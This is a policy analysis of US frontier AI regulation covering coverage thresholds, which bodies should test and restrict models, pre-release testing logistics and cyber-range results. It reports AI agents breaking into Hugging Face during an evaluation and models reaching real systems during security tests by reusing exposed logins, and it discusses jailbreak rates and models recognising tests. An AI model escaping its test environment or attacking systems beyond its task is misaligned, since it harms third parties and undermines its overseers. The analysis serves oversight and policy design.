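A different mix of spending and compute thresholds would cover this developer from the start. SB 27, introduced in California on 8 December 2026, would limit how much of their computing power the biggest developers devote to frontier AI research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who have advised a co-sponsor of the bill, explain in *Analyzing SB 27* (2026) that it applies to a developer that has spent more than $1 billion on such research in the past year and has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations. Spending is the main test of which developers are covered. The compute threshold, also the level at which EU law presumes that a model poses systemic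 risk, mainly excludes companies that don't train big models.

### Models without customers

Rules that take effect at release can miss a developer's most capable model, because that model may not be public. 机器之心 describes three unreleased models in Anthropic's December charts, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model.

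The FRONTIER Act covers internal use fairly well for the biggest developers. A large developer must explain in its framework how it decides whether to use a model internally, and must normally send the government a summary of the risks from internal use every three months. For very large developers, the verifiers must also assess those risks.

The definition of a large developer is weak because it requires a developer to meet the revenue condition as well as the spending condition. A laboratory that spent $20 billion on research and sold almost nothing would fall outside both upper tiers.

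A spending condition alone would fix this, and so would a list of alternative conditions, such as the one in the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot measure. Its measures of size include a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion in capital raised for AI, and more than 500 staff working on AI. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), which advises California's legislature, to be covered a company would also have to control systems above an ability threshold set by a new state commission.

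The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) sets out recommendations to strengthen the state's framework with baseline standards that all AI companies must follow, and with independent testing during training and development as well as deployment. Testing should start before release, but "all AI companies" includes many whose models pose no security risk, so the state would probably still need thresholds for the more expensive duties.

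A law that covers a developer may still not cover what the developer's models do. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, California said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The FRONTIER Act requires developers to report loss of control regardless of how much harm it causes. It would probably have covered the attack, provided the models involved had used more than 10^26 operations.

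### Published weights and foreign developers

Most rules for published weights have to apply before publication. The FRONTIER Act lists the release of weights as an example of a substantial modification. If releasing the weights calls for a new risk assessment, a developer that already sells the frontier model as a hosted service would have to publish a new report before or when it releases them.

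The bill is less clear about people who modify a model that someone else has published. It counts the original training run together with the later changes, but does not specify whether this applies when different organizations did the work. If it does, a university that slightly adjusts a downloaded model could become a frontier developer. If not, a company could add dangerous abilities to someone else's very large model and have no obligations under the bill.

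Emergency orders have a similar problem. They cover modified versions of a model and later models trained largely on its outputs, but they bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts in concert with them. Someone who has downloaded the weights and runs them independently seems to fall outside these groups.

The bill covers foreign developers that operate in American interstate or foreign commerce, wherever their headquarters are, but enforcing it against them is harder. A foreign company that sells a hosted service to Americans could lose that market, whereas one that gives its weights away and owns nothing in the United States could ignore the fines. Officials would also struggle to prove that such a company had passed the thresholds. About half of the notable models in Epoch AI's database have no compute figure, and many of these are the newest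 leading models, as Our World in Data notes. Ability is the only trigger that outsiders can check for a published model without the developer's help.

Whether the ability threshold is fixed or relative to the frontier affects which models the rules reach. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for mandatory government testing of "frontier-defining" models before release, partly because their capabilities may be new and their risks less understood. That is a sensible use of scarce testers. But a published model six months behind the frontier would rarely qualify, whereas a fixed threshold would cover it if it matched the hacking skills that led Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview.

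### Predictable numbers or accurate tests?

Numerical thresholds let developers work out their duties before committing any money, and officials can apply them without laboratory testing. They also leave officials little room to manipulate the result, which matters a lot after the events of June 2026. But Anthropic's disclosure greatly weakens the case for relying on a single compute figure, since a predictable threshold can still miss most of a leading developer's models.

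Ability tests are better at identifying danger, but they can't be the first step, because someone has to decide which models to test and get access to them. Results can also change when testers find better prompts or give a model better tools, so a developer might learn after release that a model it thought was exempt falls under the rules.

If a rule covers a harmless model, the developer wastes only some time on a report, but if it misses a dangerous one, the model might be released without anyone outside the company examining it. It therefore makes sense to set a low threshold for duties that take little work and a higher one for more demanding duties.

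The rules could use a developer's spending to determine whether it must tell the government about its strongest models, including those used internally. A modest compute threshold, which officials could raise or lower, would exclude companies that merely use AI. Officials could then use capability tests to determine which models need stronger safeguards or a delay before release. The power to designate a dangerous model from a small or foreign developer would still be useful, provided that officials had to apply published criteria and explain their decision. This approach is more complicated than a single threshold, and it depends on testers whose results both officials and developers accept, because a disputed result would leave a developer unsure of its duties.

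## Mandate: which body should be responsible, and for what

Developers and officials are more likely to accept a test result if the tester has no stake in it, and that depends on what other work the same body does. Governing frontier models involves five functions:

- setting standards, which means deciding what counts as an adequate test, safeguard or frontier AI framework
- testing models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards
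- supervising developers, which means checking that they follow the rules and penalising those that don't
- deciding on restrictions, such as delaying a release or withdrawing a model
- promoting the industry, for example by helping domestic companies to grow and export.

The US Commerce Department already does most of this. It contains NIST, which writes technical standards, and the testing centre CAISI. It restricted Anthropic's models in June, and it has traditionally promoted American business. The FRONTIER Act would also have it supervise developers.

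### Which functions to keep apart

The usual precedent for separating promotion from supervision is the breakup of the US Atomic Energy Commission. A 1954 law required the commission both to encourage civilian nuclear power and to protect the public from it. By the early 1970s critics were accusing it of being too lenient with an industry it was trying to build. In hearings that began in 1972 on emergency cooling systems, some of its own experts testified that they doubted the safety criteria it had adopted. Congress abolished the commission in 1974. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and safety, while another agency, later absorbed into the Department of Energy, took over research and development.

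After the accident at the Three Mile Island power station in 1979, a presidential commission found that the old promotional philosophy still influenced the new regulator. The division also left the national laboratories on the development side, so the regulator had to set up a research office and pay those laboratories for much of its work. A body that only regulates tends to be slow, because it takes the blame for an accident but gains little when a safe reactor opens. In 2024 Congress ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear energy.

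Even so, the original reason for the split applies to AI. An official whose success depends on AI exports has a reason to be lenient with a leading exporter's model or harsh with a foreign one.

The argument for separating testing from restriction is that engineers will probably explain a model's weaknesses more freely to a tester who can't take it off the market. The British institute works on this basis. But whoever decides on restrictions may ignore the tester, as seems to have happened in June. A law could reduce that risk by requiring the decision-maker to obtain the tester's findings and respond to them in writing.

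There is less reason to separate testing from writing the test methods, because the people who run tests are usually the first to notice that a method has stopped working. Each additional body also needs its own experts. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology on OpenAI's blueprint of the same name, Khan (2026) points out that evaluation, standard-setting and the other new functions all compete for the same scarce experts.

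In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) nevertheless proposes splitting CAISI. A new supervisor elsewhere in the Commerce Department would take over evaluating models before release, while NIST would keep standards and the assessment of foreign adversaries' capabilities. This is a lot of reorganisation for such a small centre, and testing Chinese models takes much the same skills as testing American ones.

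### Four possible homes

The *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024, AGORA archive), a Senate proposal, suggested four options for a federal oversight body: a committee of several agencies, the Commerce Department, the Department of Energy, or a new agency. By the summer of 2026, the debate was more about what type of institution it should be.

OpenAI wanted to build up CAISI, a civilian technical institute. The White House had given classified cyber testing to the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration that could block a release from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wanted an industry-funded body under federal supervision.

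| Home | Access to secrets | Independence | Ability to hire | Standing with the public and allies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian technical institute | Borrows them from security agencies | Weak against the president, fair against industry | Limited by federal pay | Good, if it can publish |
| Intelligence agency | Direct | Weak against the president, strong against industry | Limited by federal pay and security clearance | Poor with the public, good with a few close allies |
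| Dedicated regulator | Depends on its statute | Weak against the president, fair against industry | Limited by federal pay, and starts with no staff | Good, once it has a record |
| Industry-funded body | Depends on agreements with the government | Stronger against the president, weak against industry | Best of the four | Doubtful, especially abroad |

An intelligence agency already has the classified information that evaluators may need to test a model's knowledge of weapons rigorously. A civilian institute has to be given access to it, and Khan notes that the necessary clearances and data-sharing arrangements do not exist in usable form. But an agency that hacks foreign networks has a conflict of interest, because it can exploit the software flaws a model finds and may prefer to leave them unfixed. In May, Tech Policy Press wrote that an evaluation system led by the intelligence community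 was taking shape even though the White House had called off signing an executive order on AI.

It is now hard to make any government body independent of the president. Gadinis (2026) argues in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* that every federal agency except the Federal Reserve has answered to the White House since the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026. A dedicated regulator would still have its own statute and a single job, but the president could dismiss its leaders at will.

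Thomas sees it as a major advantage of an industry-funded body that the president can't dismiss the board of a private non-profit, but the same protection may make the body unlawful. Morgan (2026) argues in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* that FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator, violates the Constitution because it enforces federal law without properly appointed officers. The paper is advocacy, since Morgan's employer, the Washington Legal Foundation, is making this argument in court. Still, a private body that could keep a model off the market would invite the same challenge.

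Gadinis prefers the way accountants set international standards. Since 2001, a private board has written the rules with full-time members who have no ties to accounting firms and are paid by a foundation they don't control. Securities regulators can veto appointments to the board but have no other power over it. More than 140 jurisdictions require its standards. An AI board that only wrote standards would be easier to defend in court than one that also enforced them, but another body would have to test the models and punish violations.

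The industry-funded body's clearest advantage is in hiring. Thomas estimates that a high-quality AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year and doubts that Congress would let civil servants earn as much. Being part of government evidently doesn't prevent hiring altogether, since the British institute has far more staff than CAISI. But any testing body will have to recruit from the companies it examines, so Khan wants conflict-of-interest rules and a waiting period before staff can return to those companies.

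Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy expect allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to let an industry-funded body judge international standards (*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Council on Foreign Relations). In the United States, the Washington Examiner has called self-regulators opaque and unaccountable, as it notes in *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), although that article supports one for AI.

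The civilian institute seems best suited to do the testing. Congress could fix most of its weaknesses with funding, security clearances and better pay, whereas secrecy is part of an intelligence agency's work and an industry-funded body will always depend on the industry.

### Hassabis's standards body

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private non-profit that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Brokers have to belong to it and pay for it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves its rules and can change them.

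Hassabis proposed a Frontier AI Standards Body on this pattern in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (14 July 2026). Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, and industry would provide most of its funding. The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as frontier, including foreign models and those with published weights.

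At first, developers would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and the national laboratories to test for cyber, biological and other dangers, and perhaps for signs of deception. Once the tests had proved effective, frontier models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough. Hassabis wanted it running by the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

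Defining frontier models by ability avoids the main weakness of a compute threshold. The body would also eventually write tests that developers had not seen, so they couldn't train models to pass them. But Hassabis does not specify who would decide that the tests were good enough to become compulsory. If the board decided, the companies paying for it could press for delay. A slowdown agreed among competitors might also break antitrust law, and Thomas wants Congress to make an exception for safety coordination.

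Thomas would protect the body from its members mainly through its board. FINRA has 12 public governors and 10 from industry, and the AI body would have a similar majority of independents. Member developers would elect the industry governors, while each new independent would need the support of most industry governors and most sitting independents. A charge on companies that supply computing power, within limits set by statute, would fund the body, so no single developer would have much control over its budget. The charge is a good idea, but letting industry governors veto the people who are supposed to outvote them seems a large concession to make for independents whom the industry respects.

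### What became of the White House plan

Within days of Hassabis's essay, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), which reprints the story, describes a regulator that would report to the SEC and says White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing the proposal. Gadinis, writing in September, says the regulator would report to a Treasury official instead. The difference matters because the SEC has long supervised self-regulators but, as Thomas notes, can't judge a test for cyber or biological threats.

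Officials then drafted an executive order to create a self-regulatory organisation and circulated it within the administration. The Information reported in August that the order had stalled (*Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*). It did not win enough support within the administration, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. On 14 September the president posted that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

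The companies continued without the government. OpenAI confirmed the next day that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). As of late September, they hoped to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, with no government oversight. Stan reports that it would set standards for testing before release, incident reports and certifying outside auditors, but that its enforcement powers were still undefined.

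This plan copies FINRA's funding but not the source of its authority, which is that a broker who leaves FINRA generally can't go on dealing with the public. A developer that disliked a voluntary authority's finding could leave and keep selling its models. The authority could still produce useful common standards, which a public tester might adopt.

### Five unresolved questions

Nguyen and colleagues think a body modelled on FINRA could work, but see unresolved questions about independence, national security, legitimacy, access and talent, and measurement. The group includes the NSA's former chief AI officer and a former chief AI adviser at NIST.

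They worry that an industry-funded tester would lack independence, and compare it with the credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the companies they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. They propose dividing the work by source of funding. AI companies could pay for shared testing tools, but only neutral funders could pay for defining "safe" and "tested", and institutions with a public-interest record, such as the research organisation RAND, would run the evaluations. This would protect the standards better than a majority on the board would. But someone has to supply the neutral funding, and Congress has so far given CAISI very little.

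A body with early access to every leading model would also be a major target for spies, and some of its findings would themselves be dangerous. Nguyen and colleagues want to settle who sees what before the first such finding. The public would get ratings, the developer confidential findings, and the government the classified details. A small group with security clearances would use intelligence to improve the tests, but the government would not write the tests.

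One proposal would make the body more legitimate by reserving seats for allied governments and public-interest groups, and by protecting funding for work on issues such as privacy. The seats would help, although allied members could not see everything. Adding social effects to the mandate is riskier, because a body set up to test AI models for weapons knowledge would have to spread its few experts over questions that other agencies can study.

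Developers currently decide for each release whether outsiders can test the model. Nguyen and colleagues propose putting funding and access, including access to internal models, into one multi-year agreement so that a company could not quietly withdraw either. They would also make evaluation a profession, with scholarships and stable careers, so that talented people don't treat the job as a step towards working for a developer.

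Their strongest objection to Hassabis's plan concerns measurement. They think the science is too immature to certify a model on one set of results, and would instead certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring. If they are right, a compulsory pass mark would often lead to models being stopped or cleared on weak evidence. A test can still justify action against a particular model, because showing that a model can do something dangerous is easier than showing that it can't.

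### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026) proposes keeping the mandate inside government. Congress would make CAISI permanent, and the centre's director would report to a Cabinet-level official. The centre would get faster hiring, better pay, secure computers, and staff and data from the security agencies. It would test models, certify private assessors, and measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development.

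Once CAISI had enough capacity, developers would have to submit their most capable models for evaluation before public release. CAISI would recommend safeguards but could not approve or block a release. The developer would decide, then publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed a deadline set in law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

Khan objects that this makes a mandatory evaluation closer to advice. Publishing a warning doesn't stop the release, and suing a developer after a biological attack is too late to prevent it. The deadline adds to the problem because the rule would be weakest when CAISI was busiest. Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission. That seems right, as long as officials can use it only once for each model. Otherwise an underfunded tester could hold up releases indefinitely.

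Timing is another problem. OpenAI wants federal law to displace state laws on the same risks. Congress could do that at once, while the test methods and qualified assessors would take years to develop. Khan fears a gap after the state rules end and before the federal ones work. OpenAI partly addresses this by calling for preemption only "with this comprehensive federal framework in place", but Congress could enact the framework long before anyone can run the tests.

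Khan also finds that important terms, including "severe risk", are undefined. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, but the definition of an incident that companies must report was still unsettled four years later. CAISI would also design its methods with AI developers and rely on their measurements, so the developers could influence what counts as dangerous. Khan accepts that CAISI needs their expertise, but wants published methods, independent checks and a public body with the final say over the text.

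Separating testing from restriction is sound, even though OpenAI has a commercial interest in a tester that can't block its products. But the blueprint gives nobody the power to restrict. Officials could presumably still use export controls, as they did ten days after the blueprint appeared.

### What a mandate must say

A well-drafted mandate assigns every function to a named body and settles the points that these proposals leave open:

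- Risks. The law lists the security risks it covers, defines them or sets a date by which officials must do so, and leaves other harms to other agencies.
- Testing. One civilian body tests models and has the final say on test methods, after hearing from developers.
- Secrets. Security agencies must lend the testers staff, data and secure computers by a fixed date. They can withhold details that would help an attacker, but they can't suppress a whole finding.
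- Decisions. A named official outside the testing body decides on restrictions and must answer its findings in writing. The law specifies what happens if a test is late.
- Conflicts of interest. Neither the testers nor that official may have a duty to promote the industry, and staff must wait before joining a company they have examined.
- Timing. Each new duty starts, and each state law gives way, only when the responsible body has the staff and methods to do the work.

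The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department the power to supervise developers and issue emergency orders, but the Secretary of Commerce is also responsible for promoting American exports. Congress could give the emergency power to an official in another department. If it prefers to leave that power with the Secretary, it should at least bar the officials who promote AI exports from advising on the orders.

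## Government testing before release

Pre-release testing means testing by someone other than the developer before a model reaches outside users. Testers usually have to finish within weeks and work with the developer's help. They examine what the model can do, such as whether it can break into a network, and whether its safeguards stop customers from misusing those abilities. Abilities and safeguards need different testing methods, because a very capable model may still refuse every dangerous request.

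### From notice to retest

Testing begins when the developer tells the government that a model is coming. The notice should include the planned release date, the developer's own test results and any new abilities, so that testers can reserve staff and computers. It should arrive well before training ends, since a good test can take months to build.

Testers then need secure access. In the simplest arrangement, the developer hosts the model and testers send it requests over a private connection. The weights stay where they are, but the developer may be able to read the requests, which is a problem if they contain classified knowledge about weapons. Moving a copy of the weights to a government facility solves that problem but gives thieves a second target. Testers also have to isolate the test from outside systems. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*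 that in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed login details.

It makes sense to start with cheap tests, such as sets of questions or short exercises, and to keep the expensive ones for models that do well. For cyber attacks, the expensive test is a cyber range, a simulated network that the model has to break into by itself. Nobody can safely run the equivalent for a biological weapon, so testers have to use proxies, such as whether the model can correct mistakes in a laboratory procedure. It is unclear how well these predict what the model could do in a real attack.

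Testers try to draw out the model's best performance, a practice called elicitation. They give it better tools, more time and expert hints, because a determined attacker will try all of these.

The testers then compare the results with a threshold. A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that the model's early results were too strong to rule out this level. This standard of proof is cautious because it doesn't require anyone to have demonstrated the ability. A government that waited for a demonstration would act later, and weaker tests would lengthen the delay.

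Finally, the testers report to the developer and to the official who decides on restrictions. The developer can correct factual errors and repair weak safeguards. The testers then rerun the relevant tests to see whether the repairs work.

### Levels of access

Testers' conclusions depend heavily on which version of the model they get. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5% of requests tied to advanced cyber work, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, a permissive version for approved defenders, responded to 95%. A tester with the ordinary version would learn that it refuses these requests, but almost nothing about what it could do for someone who bypassed the refusals.

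OpenAI also offers defenders GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber guardrails, and this version responded to just 2%. Most of the refusals evidently came from the model's own training rather than the filters around it. A law that entitled testers to a model "without guardrails" could therefore give them one that still refuses nearly everything they need to ask.

| Access | What a tester can conclude | What stays unknown |
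|---|---|---|
| The product as customers will get it | What an ordinary user can obtain, and how well the safeguards resist known tricks | What the model could do without the safeguards |
| A version that rarely refuses | What the model can do for someone who defeats the safeguards | Whether the public safeguards work |
| The model's written reasoning during tests | Why an attempt failed, and whether the model seemed to recognise the test | How the model behaves in real work |
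| The developer's internal records | How the model behaved in internal use, and whether the developer's own results agree | Dangers that nobody has looked for |
| The weights | What a thief could do after retraining the model | How well the hosted product's filters work |

Testers need at least the first two levels, because neither can replace the other. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests that used jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's safeguards), up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got through, and an attacker can keep trying. OpenAI has other protections, including closer monitoring of accounts it considers risky. An outside tester would have to attack all the protections together to find out how much these add.

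Internal records matter most for assessing loss of control. The July break-in at Hugging Face happened during a developer's own evaluation, and a tester who measured only the finished model's skills might never have learned of it.

### The Zero Energy range

On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range so far. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) contrasts it with The Last Ones, a small, weakly defended network that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete, in April. Zero Energy's designers gave it stronger security and did not plant a way in, so any model that succeeded had to find a route they had not intended.

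The range simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes three separate groups of Windows systems, for corporate work, management and research. Each model started on a Linux machine that could reach the network but had no login details for it. The goal was to take control of the research systems by recovering a scrambled form of their main administrator's password.

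| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Both Astra models did original security research, forming hypotheses, testing them and building their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

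The institute listed the test's limits in unusual detail. It had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what the public can do with the models. The range had automated protection but no security staff watching for intruders. AISI had also turned off a set of Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation, and the network was small, with no cloud services or real users. A mistake in setting up the router let the models pose as machines already inside the network. The test is therefore better evidence of what a model can do after gaining a foothold than of whether it can gain one. The next version will test the two separately, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

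Other limits of the tests suggest that the results understate what the models can do. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because better tools, a larger budget or a human guide could have improved them. GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompts.

AISI considers the results consistent with OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. That seems fair under the second way of reaching that level, but the judgment depends heavily on what counts as "hardened". In September, Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, had found that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets (*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*). Both findings may be right, because the testers used different targets. But a legal threshold that used "hardened" without defining it could lead to opposite decisions about the same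 model.

According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), AISI spent only four days, 10 to 13 November, testing the model before its release. OpenAI published its report on the model on 17 November. Twelve runs at the median price cost about $2,000, but the range took five months to design, build and secure, which is longer than OpenAI took to release all three models. A testing body will therefore spend far more on developing tests than on running them, and it needs to start building the next test before a model solves the current one.

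### What ten failures rule out

Suppose a model fails a range in all ten attempts. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of ten failures is (1 − p)^10, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.26. Ten failures therefore rule out only success rates above roughly 26%, at 95% confidence. An attacker using a model with a 26% success rate would have a 95% chance of getting in at least once in ten tries.

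Testers would need 299 failures in a row to rule out success rates above 1%. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per attempt, that would come to about $50,000. The actual cost would probably be higher, because failed attempts tend to use their whole budget. A government can afford this for the few tests that matter most.

Running more attempts only reduces the risk of being misled by chance. If all 299 attempts used the same poor tools, a better tool might make most of them succeed, and the calculation does not account for that. Successes are much more informative. Twelve successes in twelve attempts put the success rate above about 78% at the same level of confidence, and better tools could only raise it.

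### How many teams a deadline requires

Suppose the law allows 30 days for a test and a full test takes one team 20 days. Each team can then test only one model before the deadline, so if six models arrive together, the testing body needs six teams. It would need three if a test took 15 days and two if it took ten.

Developers don't release models on a schedule, however. Khan counts roughly five frontier laboratories. If each submitted about five models a year, the total would be around 24, or two a month. Suppose each test occupies a team for the full 30 days. Two models would be under test on average, so two teams might seem enough. But models that arrive at random will often find both teams busy. If those models go out untested, Erlang's loss formula, which engineers developed to work out how many lines a telephone exchange needs, gives the following shares:

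| Teams | Models that go out untested |
|---|---|
| 2 | 40% |
| 3 | 21% |
| 4 | 10% |
| 5 | 4% |
| 6 | 1% |

The true shares would probably be higher, because competitors often release models close together. If each team had 15 people, five teams would need 75, just below the 80 to 150 technical staff that the Federation of American Scientists proposed for an enlarged American centre. Testers are also not interchangeable, so a body with five cyber groups and one biology group can fully test only one model at a time.

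### When the time runs out

Under OpenAI's blueprint, a developer may release a model if the government misses its testing deadline. In the example above, a body with two teams would therefore leave 40% of models untested, even though testing is mandatory. Developers would also have little reason to provide access or documents quickly, because delay would bring them closer to automatic permission to release.

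Under the opposite rule, a developer cannot release a model until the testers finish, so the developer bears any delay caused by government understaffing. The rule also lets officials block a company they dislike by doing nothing, without giving a reason or issuing an order that a court could review.

A better rule would begin the testing period only when the testers have working access to the versions they need, and pause it whenever the developer withdraws that access. At the deadline, the testers would have to report whatever they had found. They could then extend the period once, by a fixed length, if they gave written reasons.

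What happens after the extension should depend on whether the developer can reverse the release. A developer could release a hosted model with its safeguards on while testing continues, because it can still switch the model off. Nobody can recall published weights, so it is reasonable to require a completed test before a developer publishes them. Congress would have to give the testers enough money, or the rule would amount to a ban on publishing weights.

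### Secret tests and published ones

A published test lets outsiders check the method and compare models, but it becomes less useful over time. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability. The model scored 39% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The newer flaws may have been harder, or the model may have seen the older ones in its training data. In either case, the original test could no longer measure differences between the strongest models.

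Another reason to keep tests about biological and nuclear weapons secret is that the answer key would help anyone trying to build one.

But a secret test can be wrong without anyone outside noticing. AISI disclosed the router error in Zero Energy, so readers could adjust their view of the result. Executive Order 14409 has the director of the NSA set the standard for classified cyber tests and decide which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outside expert can catch mistakes. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money. The federation concedes that this would take more time and resources. The centres would also be less independent than they sound, because the Defense Department,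 which includes the NSA, would choose them. They would still be worth using because they could catch technical errors.

Testers can keep the current questions secret and still publish their method, the number of attempts, the time and tools they gave the model, and which version they tested. Once they replace a set of questions, they can publish the old ones too, except those about weapons.

### Testing after release

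A test result applies to one version of a model with one set of tools, and developers change both. An early version of Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones in three of ten attempts and a later version in six, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. That improvement could be luck, since two equally good versions would differ by at least three successes about a quarter of the time. But the later version also solved a test on a simulated industrial control system in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had solved that test.

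Developers are better placed than governments to watch a model in use. OpenAI monitors full records of GPT-6 Astra's work, including its written reasoning, and repeats jailbreaks from earlier testing to check that they still fail. This monitoring and testing can reveal behaviour that no four-day test would produce. But the developer runs it and sees the results first, so a government that relied on it alone would again know only what the company chose to share.

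Pre-release testing and monitoring depend on each other. A framework can link them by listing the events that require a new test, such as a substantially changed model, a new jailbreak that works widely, or tools that let an old model do much more. Most retests would be cheap because the range, which is the expensive part, would already be built.

### The cost to defenders

Software makers and security teams also want the newest model, and they can't use it while it waits for approval. In November, NCSC head Richard Horne said that the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month, and that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months*). A better model would presumably find flaws that current models miss.

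Delaying a release does more harm the sooner attackers get a similar model. AISI found that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber ability, down from six to ten months in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. A 30-day wait would use up between a seventh and a quarter of that lead. The loss would be smaller if open-model developers learn partly by copying released closed models, because the wait would then slow them down too. AISI cautions that the result doesn't predict whether open models will match the most recent jumps in ability.

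Releasing a model to everyone early would not necessarily favour defenders. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Two months later the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, which it attributed largely to ready-made hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegal resellers. The attackers exploited no new weaknesses, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Getting a frontier model 30 days sooner would probably not have saved victims who had left familiar weaknesses open.

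The objection is stronger against a rule that makes defenders wait for the government to finish. Executive Order 14409 gives the government access before the trusted partners. Testers could instead spend the first few days looking for alarming behaviour, then let vetted companies start defensive work under monitoring while the longer tests continued. This would create more opportunities for a leak and give those companies an advantage over their rivals. But they would get the model weeks earlier, and testers could learn from their experience what to examine next.

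## Private verifiers: licensing, payment and independence

A good test shows what one version of a model can do. It can't show whether the developer protects the weights from thieves, or whether it would hold back a model when its own rules tell it to. To find that out, someone has to examine the company as well as the model, and the main American proposals would let private firms do much of this work. It consists of three separate jobs:

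- Testing measures a model's abilities and the strength of its safeguards.
- A compliance audit checks whether a developer follows its own published frontier AI framework.
- An adequacy assessment judges whether that framework would keep the risk acceptably low if the developer did follow it.

Claude Mythos Preview illustrates the difference between checking whether a developer follows its framework and checking whether the framework is adequate. Anthropic withheld the model although its framework did not require this. If the company had sold the model to everyone, a compliance auditor would have had no objection, but someone assessing adequacy would have asked why the rules allowed it. Testing and auditing can also catch different failures. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that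 a test can reveal that a model crossed a danger threshold and the developer did not react, while an inspection can reveal that the developer never ran its tests.

### From the Great American AI Act to H.R. 9925

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026. The draft would have required every large frontier developer to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO) licensed by CAISI, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Most of the criticism was about preemption. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, recounts that more than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter opposing the draft's preemption provisions.

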